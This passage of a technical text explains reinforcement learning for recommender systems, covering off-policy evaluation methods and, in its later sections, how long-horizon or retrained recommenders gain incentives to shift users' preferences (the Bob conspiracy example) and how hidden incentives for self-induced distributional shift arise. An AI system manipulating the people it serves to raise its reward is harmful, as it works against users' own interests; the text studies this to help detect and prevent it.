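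The cap *c* keeps a few examples from dominating the training. The researchers got their best results with a cap of 0.5, which restricts the correction considerably. The new policy starts as a copy of their model of the old one, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight at 0.5. During training, a sequence's weight can fall if the sequence becomes less likely under the new policy, but no weight can rise above 0.5.

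They trained the system on a public dataset of five billion interactions with music tracks. The reward was 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the person heard, with γ = 0.9. All the results are offline. The new policy scored 0.631 per session on an estimate that combines logged rewards with a model of listeners, compared with 0.618 for a model trained to predict the next track that people would like or finish. Using ten factors was slightly better than using one (0.631 against 0.625), and fifteen gave no further benefit. Without any correction, the policy scored 0.613, which was lower than the next-track model.

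These differences are small, and Matveev and colleagues give no margins of error. Another of their estimates put the new policy at 1.47, while listeners' actual average under the old system was 0.59, so the choice of estimator changes the result far more than the choice of policy does. The return counts only rewards within a session, so the method does not account for whether people come back.

The same paper tests a way of looking ahead without retraining. Before each recommendation, the program simulates several sequences of eight tracks, predicts the listener's responses, and plays the first track of the best sequence. With enough simulations, the model trained only on immediate responses scored slightly higher than the policy gradient system. But the researchers point out that the same model of listeners selected and scored the sequences, so the result doesn't show that real listeners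 would be happier.

### When retraining makes a "myopic" system far-sighted

Many companies already do something close to policy improvement without calling it reinforcement learning. They train a model to predict a long-run metric, such as total watch time in a session, then show whichever item has the highest prediction. Engineers often call such a system myopic because it considers one recommendation at a time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that this description can be wrong if the company keeps retraining the model. The usual cycle has three steps:

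1. Show each user the item with the highest predicted long-run metric.
2. Record what happens, including the metric.
3. Retrain the model on the new records and return to step 1.

The third step estimates the Q-function of the policy that has just been running, and the first step then picks the action with the highest estimated value, so each cycle is one policy improvement step. Repeating these steps is called *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that reaches the best possible policy in any system with finitely many states and actions if the estimates are accurate. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the system's real horizon is the longest horizon among the metrics it predicts.

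A system like this was never myopic by the definition used here, since its score already includes later rewards. Retraining can make it plan further ahead than its first version suggests. The first version accounts for what happens later under the old policy, but after several rounds of retraining the system may have found a long plan that nobody designed. A company that wants to know how far ahead its recommender plans therefore has to look at the metric and the retraining schedule as well as the algorithm. If the metric is the immediate click, retraining will not lengthen the horizon, because the clickbait site would compare 1.0 with 0.6 every time and keep showing clickbait.

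Carroll and colleagues note that real systems are more complicated than this. Accurate predictions of long-run metrics are hard to obtain, users and content change between rounds, and companies often filter or rearrange the results to add variety. The researchers say nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect. Retraining also needs some random recommendations. If the company trains on several months of data, the model learns the average effect of several past policies, which the theory does not cover.

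The type of metric also matters. Total watch time until the end of a session is a proper return, because every recommendation in the session is scored up to the same end point. "Clicks over this visit and the next" covers a window that moves forward with every visit, and retraining on it may never settle. The clickbait example shows this if there is no discounting and a disillusioned reader gives 0.3 instead of 0.2. Under a policy of always showing clickbait, clickbait scores 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 and a sound article scores 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the site switches to sound articles. Under the new policy, a sound article scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and clickbait still scores 1.3, so the site switches back and would keep alternating indefinitely.

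### Gains that need several changes

One improvement step tests each change assuming the rest of the policy stays the same, so it misses any plan whose first action helps only if later actions change too. Suppose a language app always shows a popular lesson that gives a reward of 0.5 per visit. It could instead show a grammar lesson that gives no reward but prepares the learner for an advanced lesson, which gives 2.0 at the next visit. Any other lesson gives less, and the preparation wears off after one visit. With γ = 0.9, the current policy is worth 5.0. Showing the grammar lesson once is worth only 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5, because the app would follow it with the popular lesson and waste the preparation.

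A second step can find the plan. In the first step, the app learns to show the advanced lesson to the few learners who are already prepared, which makes being prepared worth 2.0 + 4.5 = 6.5. In the second, the grammar lesson is worth 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, more than the popular one. Alternating the grammar and advanced lessons is worth about 9.5. The log must contain some prepared learners, so the app must sometimes show the grammar lesson at random. FQI could find the same plan from a single log, because its targets use the value of the best later choice, but it would be subject to all the errors described in the previous section.

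The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) suggest that a single improvement step can still capture a good part of the benefit. One step using SARSA earned significantly more than a myopic policy, and Q-learning, which searches for the best policy as FQI does, earned more again. According to the paper, the SARSA policy would keep improving if it were repeatedly deployed and retrained, with some exploration.

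Repeating the improvement step may not help when separate teams control different parts of an app. At Spotify, a show's predicted stickiness depends partly on whether the rest of the app reminds people about it. Spotify improves the banner's policy while treating those reminders as fixed. Maystre and colleagues describe this as improving one component at a time, and suggest that repeating the process for each component would in theory lead to the best overall policy. But it might not if two components have to change together. For example, people might play a two-part documentary only if the banner shows part one and the row below shows part two. If either team changes its recommendation alone, listening falls, so neither team will make the change.

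The same problem can arise between users. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020) gives an example with six users and three content providers, who stop producing if their audience gets too small. The myopic policy sends three users to the first provider, two to the second and one to the third. The third provider then closes, and its only user gets nothing from then on. The better policy permanently moves one user from the first provider to the second and another from the second to the third. Those two users each lose very little, and all three providers survive.

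If every provider needs at least two users, neither of these moves works alone. The first move leaves the third provider with one user, and the second move saves the third provider but closes the second provider. One user could also move straight from the first provider to the third, though that provider's content may suit her much less. A system that values each person's recommendations separately would not find the combined move. Meta's model explicitly assumes that users do not affect one another, so its Q-function would not capture such an effect even with unlimited data.

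## Evaluating a long-horizon policy from logged data

After training a new policy, a team must decide whether to deploy it. The policy's Q-function is a poor basis for this decision because its forecasts can be far too high, as in the example where the log did not record trust. A live test is more reliable, but a bad policy can drive people away during the test. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids that risk by using data collected under the old policy to estimate how the new one would perform.

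### Importance sampling

The average reward in the log describes only the old policy. *Importance sampling* corrects it by giving more weight to users who happened to receive what the new policy would have shown them. Write π₀ for the logging policy and π for the new one. The probability of a user's whole history τ under π is

$$\Pr(\tau \mid \pi) = d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

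Here $d_0$ is the chance that a user starts in state $s_1$, and *P* describes how she responds. The team knows neither, but both are the same under the two policies. Dividing by the probability of the same history under π₀ therefore cancels them and leaves only the ratios of action probabilities, $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)$. The estimate is the average over *n* users of each return multiplied by its weight:

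$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t^{(i)}$$

It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

For example, suppose the clickbait site chose between its two articles at random for three visits, and half of its readers arrived trusting. To evaluate a policy of always showing sound articles, importance sampling gives a weight of 2³ = 8 to the one reader in eight who received three sound articles, and zero to everyone else. Without discounting, a trusting reader who received three sound articles yields a total reward of 1.8 and a disillusioned one 0.6, so the estimate is 1.2. The estimate for always showing clickbait is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.0. The method ranks the two policies correctly even though the log does not record trust, because it uses readers' actual later rewards.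 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh note in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) that it works with partial observations of the user, provided the policy bases its choices on those observations.

The estimate becomes less noisy if each reward gets its own weight. A click on the second visit cannot depend on what the site shows on the fifth, so the later ratios add only noise. Dropping them does not change the average, because the expected value of each ratio under the old policy is 1:

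$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1$$

This gives the per-step form, which Theocharous and colleagues used for most of their advertising work:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,r_t^{(i)}\prod_{j=1}^{t}\rho_j^{(i)}$$

### Why long histories make the estimate unreliable

Suppose a bank chose each logged offer at random from seven, each with probability 1/7, and the new policy shows its top-ranked offer 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other six. Each logged offer multiplies the user's weight by 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 if it matches the top-ranked offer, and by about 0.12 if it doesn't. The table shows the effect on a log of 20,000 users who all make the same number of visits. The last column gives roughly how many users the bank would need to observe under the new policy to get an equally precise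 answer.

| Visits per user | Largest weight | Users who match every time | Equivalent number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 1 in 7 | 3,520 |
| 2 | 40 | 1 in 49 | 620 |
| 3 | 250 | 1 in 343 | 109 |
| 4 | 1,575 | 1 in 2,401 | 19 |
| 5 | 9,924 | 1 in 16,807 | 3 |

With five visits, only one or two people in the log would probably match the policy at every visit, and the estimate of late rewards would depend almost entirely on them. The real bank logs contained few repeat visits. Most weights therefore had a single factor, which made the logs easier to use, but there was little long-run behaviour to evaluate.

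Making the new policy more random reduces the problem. If it shows its top-ranked option only half the time, five matches give a weight of 525. But the estimate then describes a policy that makes worse choices, so Theocharous and colleagues advise using the same amount of randomness when comparing two policies.

The weights also make most estimates too low. In a 20-step simulated driving task where returns cannot exceed 1 before weighting, Thomas and colleagues calculated that a weighted return could exceed a billion, but the largest in 100,000 histories was about 316. An estimator that is right on average can therefore be slightly too low in nearly every sample and far too high in a rare one.

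Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users, which keeps the estimate within the range of returns observed in the data. This introduces some bias but can remove most of the noise. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports a typical error of 2.14 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.29 for the weighted version.

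### Three lower bounds

A team deciding whether to release a policy mainly needs to know how bad it could plausibly be. *High-confidence off-policy evaluation* calculates a lower bound on the policy's true value that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Thomas and colleagues start from the weighted returns $X_1,\dots,X_n$, scaled so that none is negative. Standard inequalities give very loose bounds here because they depend on the largest possible weighted return. On the driving data, where the average was 0.191, the Hoeffding inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

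Their solution is to cap every weighted return at a threshold *c*. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, and $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ for the sample mean and variance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_Y^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

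A low cap discards real value, while a high one makes the second term large. The researchers use one-twentieth of the data to choose *c* and the rest to calculate the bound. On the driving data, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154.

This inequality holds for any distribution of returns, so it is safe but needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues tested it in a simulator built from a large company's advertising data, where the old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. They needed two million simulated users to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The lower bound on its clicks per user was then only 0.077, rising to 0.0803 with five million users.

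Two other bounds need less data because they rely on approximations. *Student's t-test* assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large enough samples. It subtracts a multiple of the standard error:

$$V(\pi) \;\gtrsim\; \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_X}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The *bootstrap* draws thousands of new samples from the log, calculates the average of each, and takes a value near the bottom of those averages, with corrections for skew. It assumes future returns will have the same distribution as those in the log. If no user in the log has a very large weight, no user in the new samples will either.

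*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared the three bounds on artificial data with a long upper tail. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% with larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout. These results are reassuring, but the data were far less skewed than weights that can reach a billion.

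Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues report that in the advertising simulator, the bootstrap could support a claim of improvement with as few as 50 users. At the old policy's click rate, 50 users would produce about four clicks, so it would be a mistake to release a policy on that evidence alone.

### What 95% confidence covers

Suppose the bound exceeds the old policy's value, and the team reports that it is 95% confident the new policy is better. The 95% means that if the team repeated the procedure on fresh logs, it would wrongly approve a given worse policy at most 5% of the time. The claim applies only to the average reward, as the team defined it, over the number of visits in the log and for the population that produced the log. It also treats the old policy's value as known, although that value is usually an estimate.

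The claim covers only the randomised policy. If the team tests a version that picks its top-ranked action 90% of the time and then releases one that always picks it, the bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't cover outcomes missing from the reward. A policy could pass a test on clicks while making people unsubscribe after the log ends, or raise average reward while making the service worse for occasional users.

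The guarantee also assumes that users behave as they did when the company collected the data. Theocharous and colleagues found a clear violation of this assumption in about 300,000 records from the website of a hotel and entertainment company. Over several days, the estimated click-through rate of one fixed policy fell from 10% to almost zero, then recovered. A bound calculated from the days with high click-through rates would have been badly wrong when the rate fell, however many users it included. A forecasting method that followed the trend reduced the typical prediction error from 0.036 to 0.025, but offered no guarantee.

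Each retraining produces a new policy that needs its own test. If each test has an error rate of at most δ, the chance of approving at least one bad policy in *k* rounds can be as high as *k*δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) confirms this bound while correcting a misprint in the original paper. A company that retrains every month and tests at 95% confidence could therefore have up to a 60% chance of approving a worse policy within a year.

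### Choosing among many candidates

The same problem arises within a single round. Fitted Q iteration produces a policy at every iteration, and a team may also try several values of γ. Suppose it has 20 candidates, all slightly worse than the current system, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the team would release the one with the highest estimate and report 95% confidence in it.

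Testing a policy on data that were not used to find it restores the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues search for one candidate policy using a fifth of the users, then test it on the other four-fifths. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. As in the bank experiment, each person's whole history must stay in one group. Otherwise the search could fit the candidate to the habits of people who also appear in the test.

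The final test is valid only once. If a candidate fails and the team adjusts it and tries again on the same users, those users' data has helped choose the new candidate. For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a version of their repeated-release algorithm that breaks this rule. They keep test users from earlier rounds because they expect the resulting bias to be small and the benefit of the extra data to outweigh it. A stricter alternative is to set the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted error among them. For example, a total error rate of 5% divided equally among ten tests allows 0.5% for each.

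### Methods that make stronger assumptions

When the weights are too noisy, a team can estimate the new policy's value by regression. *Fitted Q evaluation* works like fitted Q iteration, except that its targets use the actions the new policy would take instead of the highest-valued ones. It doesn't multiply weights, but *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can be badly biased where the log has poor coverage. It would also have the same error as a Q-function trained without information about trust.

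A *doubly robust* estimator begins with the regression's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Working backwards from a user's last visit, it calculates

$$\hat V_t^{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1}^{\text{DR}} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The weights would add no noise if the regression predicted every outcome perfectly, because the bracket would be zero. When the regression is wrong, the correction removes its bias on average, as long as the action probabilities are right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested this for a single decision by leaving an important term out of the regression. The regression alone had a bias of −0.072, compared with 0.002 for the doubly robust estimate, which also had a smaller overall error than importance sampling.

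Over many decisions, the correction still multiplies ratios together. *Marginalised* estimators avoid this by weighting each combination of state and action by how often it would occur under the new policy, relative to the log:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})}{d_t^{\pi_0}(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})}\;r_t^{(i)}$$

Two users who reach the same state by different routes get the same weight. According to the survey, the smallest achievable variance can then grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of decisions, provided the assumptions about the state are realistic.

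The doubly robust method can also do worse than simple weighting. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* reports an error of 0.35 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.05 for weighted importance sampling in a second sepsis simulation. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) found that importance sampling and its variants gave unreliable values on simulated robots, even though 90% of the logged actions came from the policy being evaluated.

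The marginalised estimator's advantage disappears if the state leaves out something important. If the clickbait site's three-visit log didn't record trust, the estimator would value clickbait at 1.3 and sound articles at 0.95, when the true values are 1.0 and 1.2. It would treat a reader who has just seen two sound articles the same as one who has just seen two pieces of clickbait. Importance sampling over whole histories distinguishes these readers, which is why it needs so much more data.

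### Combining early signals with older long-run data

A company may also have a few weeks of results from the new policy, along with long histories from the old one. The surrogate index uses both but requires early signals to capture the whole effect of a recommendation. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, relax this requirement. They divide the expected long-run reward into a part that early signals *z* can predict and a remainder, *h*, that also depends on the action. Their estimator is

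$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(z_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z_i \mid x_i)}\left(r_i - \hat h(x_i,a_i,z_i)\right) + \hat h(x_i,\pi)\right]$$

where *x* is what the company knows about the user and $\hat h(x,\pi)$ is the average remainder under the new policy. The weight compares how common the early signals are under each policy, and varies less than a weight based on thousands of possible recommendations.

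In the earlier retention example, clickbait raised the share of people who clicked from 50% to 70%. Clickers in the old log therefore get a weight of 1.4 and non-clickers 0.6, which gives the same mistaken forecast as the surrogate index, 54% retention. If the log also contains enough clickbait to show that people who click on it are 10 points less likely to stay than other clickers, the remainder subtracts 7 points and gives the correct 47%.

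Saito and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or the regression gets the differences between actions right for people with the same early signals. They checked it against a three-week test of three recommendation policies on about four million users of a music streaming service. When signals from the first week were used to predict streams in the third, squared errors were 9–15% higher for the doubly robust method than for their method, and 11–19% higher for the surrogate approach. This is a modest gain over a short period, and they recommend testing longer outcomes. Like the surrogate index, their method assumes comparability between the two datasets.

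Their formula treats the recommendation as a single decision, but a policy makes a series of them. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) proposes running the new policy for a few steps and using logged histories to predict its total return from the results. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) addresses the same problem for policies that take actions missing from the logged data. It would still be hard to value a policy from its first few weeks if its benefits depend on choices it makes months later.

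### Simulated users

A simulator could in principle run any policy for any length of time. But it has to predict how people respond, and Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh call accurate simulators for recommendation "notoriously hard to learn". Recent ones use language models to simulate users.

In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared eight of these simulators with a real A/B test on a large Asian shopping platform. Each simulated the same two ranking policies with the same pool of 10,000 users. The simulated change in clicks per page view ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real one. The researchers' own simulator, trained on the platform's data, came closest at 71%. Two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the change, at 158% and 215%. All eight got the direction right, but a single A/B test is little evidence that they would do so again.

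Earlier checks were less demanding. *AlignUSER* (2026) and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) both used a rank correlation to compare simulated and real results across 55 past tests on a food recommendation platform. A rank correlation can be high even if every simulated effect is far too small. In UserArena's test, AlignUSER reproduced only 2% of the real effect, but Zhao and colleagues ran every specialised simulator on the same small language model, which may have put AlignUSER at a disadvantage.

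None of these tests measured whether people came back, which can determine which policy is better in the long run. Suppose clickbait gets 0.12 clicks per visit and sound articles get 0.10. If a simulator assumes that everyone returns with probability 0.9 after each visit, users make ten visits on average, and clickbait gets 1.2 clicks per user while sound articles get 1.0. If clickbait actually lowers the probability of returning to 0.85, it gets only 0.12/0.15 = 0.8 clicks per user. The ranking changes at 0.88, so an error of two or three percentage points in this probability can lead to choosing the wrong policy. A simulator in which return does not depend on the recommendations will rank the myopic policy higher, however realistic its clicks are.

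### Deciding whether the log can answer the question

A team can do most of these checks before seeing the new policy's estimated reward, so it isn't tempted to stop checking once the estimate looks good.

1. Write down the reward, the population and the horizon. If the log follows people for one month and the question concerns six, importance sampling cannot answer it.
2. Check that the system recorded the probability of each action when it made the choice. If staff or an unrecorded rule influenced the choices, differences between users may look like effects of the recommendations.
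3. Count how often the new policy would choose something the old one never showed in that state. With non-negative rewards, the lower bound remains valid but omits whatever those choices would earn, so a good policy may fail.
4. Calculate every user's weight. The weights should average about 1. Then calculate the equivalent number of users, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, separately for each visit number. If it falls to a few dozen by the fifth visit, the log has almost no information about what happens after that.
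5. Use the random part of the log to estimate the old policy's value and compare the result with what that policy actually earned. A large gap means that something is wrong with the probabilities, the records or the method.
6. Decide what gain would justify a release, and check on the validation users whether the bound is tight enough to detect it. In the advertising simulator, a 12% gain required two million users.
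7. If the data are too thin, evaluate a smaller change. Mixing the new policy equally with random offers reduces the bank's five-visit weight from about 9,900 to 650, but any guarantee then applies only to the mixture. A marginalised estimate is another option if the team has good reason to trust its state.
8. If the log passes, choose one candidate on the validation users, test it once on the test users, and start a small live experiment with the policy that passed. If it does not, spend the effort on logging more random recommendations and following people for longer.

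## When a longer horizon rewards influencing users

A policy can pass every check in the previous section because it has changed the people it serves. Suppose that, in a video app's data, fans of celebrity feuds watch twice as much as fans of gardening. A myopic system shows gardening videos to a gardener because those are what she clicks on today. A system with a long enough horizon may show her videos about feuds until she prefers them, because she would then watch more. Since she now likes these videos, her clicks, her retention and even her answers to a satisfaction survey could all improve.

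Such a change isn't always bad. A music app that gradually introduces someone to jazz also changes their tastes, and many people would welcome it. But the training methods in earlier sections can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. They treat a person's tastes as part of the state, and they favour whichever state brings the most reward.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues, whose argument about retraining appeared earlier, built a formal model of this problem. An ordinary decision problem has a single reward function. Theirs adds a *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and an action can change θ as well as the outside state:

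$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Since a person may judge the same action differently before and after a change, somebody has to decide which judgement counts. A recommender trained on clicks settles this without anyone discussing it. Each click comes from the person as she is at that moment, so over a horizon of *H* steps the system maximises what the researchers call *real-time reward*:

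$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

Their main example is a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original views. His rewards depend on which views he holds:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
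|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The first exposure costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so the best policy depends on how many steps the system counts:

| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system gets more total reward by influencing Bob when its horizon is three steps or longer. If it instead runs forever and discounts later rewards, influencing him gives a higher discounted total when the discount factor γ is above 0.55, which corresponds to an effective horizon of only 2.2 steps.

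With his original views, Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he later came to enjoy it, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. They then apply the same numbers to a different story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the first nudge, but is glad of the next ones once she has some energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of what happens to Diana, but a formula that uses only the rewards and transitions must give the same result for both.

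Concluding that Bob is better off because 800 is more than 100 assumes that rewards from different versions of Bob are on the same scale and can be added together. Carroll and colleagues give another example that makes this assumption look doubtful. In one state of mind, a person gives inaction a reward of 5 and influence a reward of 0. In the other, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but a system that maximises real-time reward influences her at every step except the last, because her scores are higher in the second state.

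The model also defines influence relative to a baseline, which is how the person's cognitive state would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it makes that state develop differently from the baseline. This definition is deliberately broad and includes welcome changes and accidental side effects as well as manipulation.

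### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether a short horizon makes influencing users more or less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that changing the horizon can have three separate effects.

A longer horizon lets a system learn new kinds of influence in addition to those it could already learn. If it takes 20 recommendations to turn a gardener into a fan of feuds, a system trained over a horizon of 5 recommendations can't learn the whole plan.

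*The length of the horizon affects whether influencing users increases total reward.* Influence often reduces reward at first. For example, an app loses clicks when it shows feuds to a gardener who doesn't yet like them. A short horizon may end before later gains make up for that loss, as it does for Bob at two steps.

The length of the horizon affects whether the system takes the costs of influence into account. In the clickbait example, only the short-sighted system exploits the reader, because a long enough horizon includes the loss of her trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded.

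They also proved a theorem about when a long horizon makes influence optimal. It covers systems with finitely many states, no randomness and two possible reward functions, where one particular action permanently switches the person from the original function to the other. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the switch than any policy can earn without it, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise real-time reward make the switch.

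The proof works because the system loses a fixed amount of reward to reach the switch, while the gain grows with every further step. If the app loses 30 clicks by changing the gardener's tastes and then gains 0.1 extra clicks a day, it recovers the loss after 300 days. With a gain of 0.01 clicks a day, recovery takes 3,000 days, but a system with no limit on its horizon would still make the change. The theorem doesn't establish how often real users meet its condition. It also doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can change back, although the arithmetic in his case is similar.

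A horizon long enough to rule out clickbait and short enough to rule out conversion may not exist. In the clickbait example used throughout this text, sound articles earn a higher return when γ is above 0.5. The site has no incentive to convert Bob when γ is below 0.55. A site that faced both problems could therefore avoid both by setting γ to 0.52. But if Bob's first exposure reduced the reward by 50 instead of 100, converting him would increase the return at any γ above 0.4, and every possible γ would lead the site to exploit somebody.

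Testing a few horizons may also miss the problem. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a team that tested horizons of 3 and 30 would find nothing wrong. The researchers also constructed a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they don't expect real systems to behave like that.

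They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users. The horizon still determines which kinds of influence a team most needs to look for. With a short horizon, the likely problem is bait that works immediately, but with a long one the team should also look for slow changes in what people want.

### Judging by different preferences

If no horizon is safe, a team could instead change whose judgement the system tries to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to do this.

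An obvious option is to reward the system according to the preferences a person had at the start. This protects Bob if he isn't a conspiracy theorist when he signs up. If he is, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if his views start to change. The researchers call this *reward lock-in*.

An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him writing, even though he then gives every day a reward of −10.

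Another option is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it rules out helping people develop better preferences than those, and Derek still becomes a poet.

The most cautious of the eight allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, the only permitted policy is to do nothing, so the system can't nudge Diana.

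All eight options either allowed influence that seems objectionable or were too restrictive to be useful in many settings. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes it. A real team knows neither, but it can at least measure whether its system changes people. It could give a random group of users recommendations that ignore their history, keep them in that group for many months, and compare what the two groups search for unprompted. If the long-horizon system's users drift towards the most profitable topics and the others don't, the team has evidence of influence, and must then decide whether the change is more like Bob's or Diana's.

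### Hidden incentives in myopic systems

Setting γ to zero doesn't always make a system myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change their own inputs. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions, but also if its users become easier to predict, perhaps because the unpredictable ones have left. The researchers call an incentive of this kind *hidden* if the program would not learn to exploit it, however long it trained. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could expose a hidden incentive.

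They tested this with a very small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current move and its previous one, which it can't observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so a myopic program should defect every time. A program that always defects earns −0.5 per move, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice of immediate reward that makes later inputs more rewarding, such as showing feuds to a gardener.

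A standard policy gradient method with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters the new copies' settings. The reward and γ stayed the same, but with large populations the programs often learned to cooperate. Programs that happened to cooperate had higher scores when selection took place, so the method kept and copied them.

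Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed, without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, the program went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time because each move in its data was correlated with the one before. When the program is mostly cooperating, its cooperative moves tend to follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, and when it is mostly defecting, its defections tend to follow other defections and earn −0.5. Averaged over both periods, cooperation can look about as good as defection. As with the site that didn't record its readers' trust, the problem comes from leaving something important out of the state.

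The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, transfers each program to a different copy of the game after every move, so that a different program benefits from its sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although it was still as high as 20% in some runs with small populations.

They also built a simulated news site. Showing a user an article increased her interest in its topic, and each type of user visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network was trained to predict which article each visitor would click on. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but the users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Context swapping did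 not work well here.

This simulation is weak evidence about real news sites, because Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into it. The useful finding is that the two training methods produced different amounts of shift even though they had the same measure of success. The extra shift appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, so testing a weak prototype might not have revealed it.

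A company can produce the same effect without any special algorithm. If its engineers train twenty click models and keep the one with the best user retention after two months, they select for effects on users that none of the models was trained to produce. Retraining on a long-run metric can also lengthen a system's horizon, as described earlier.

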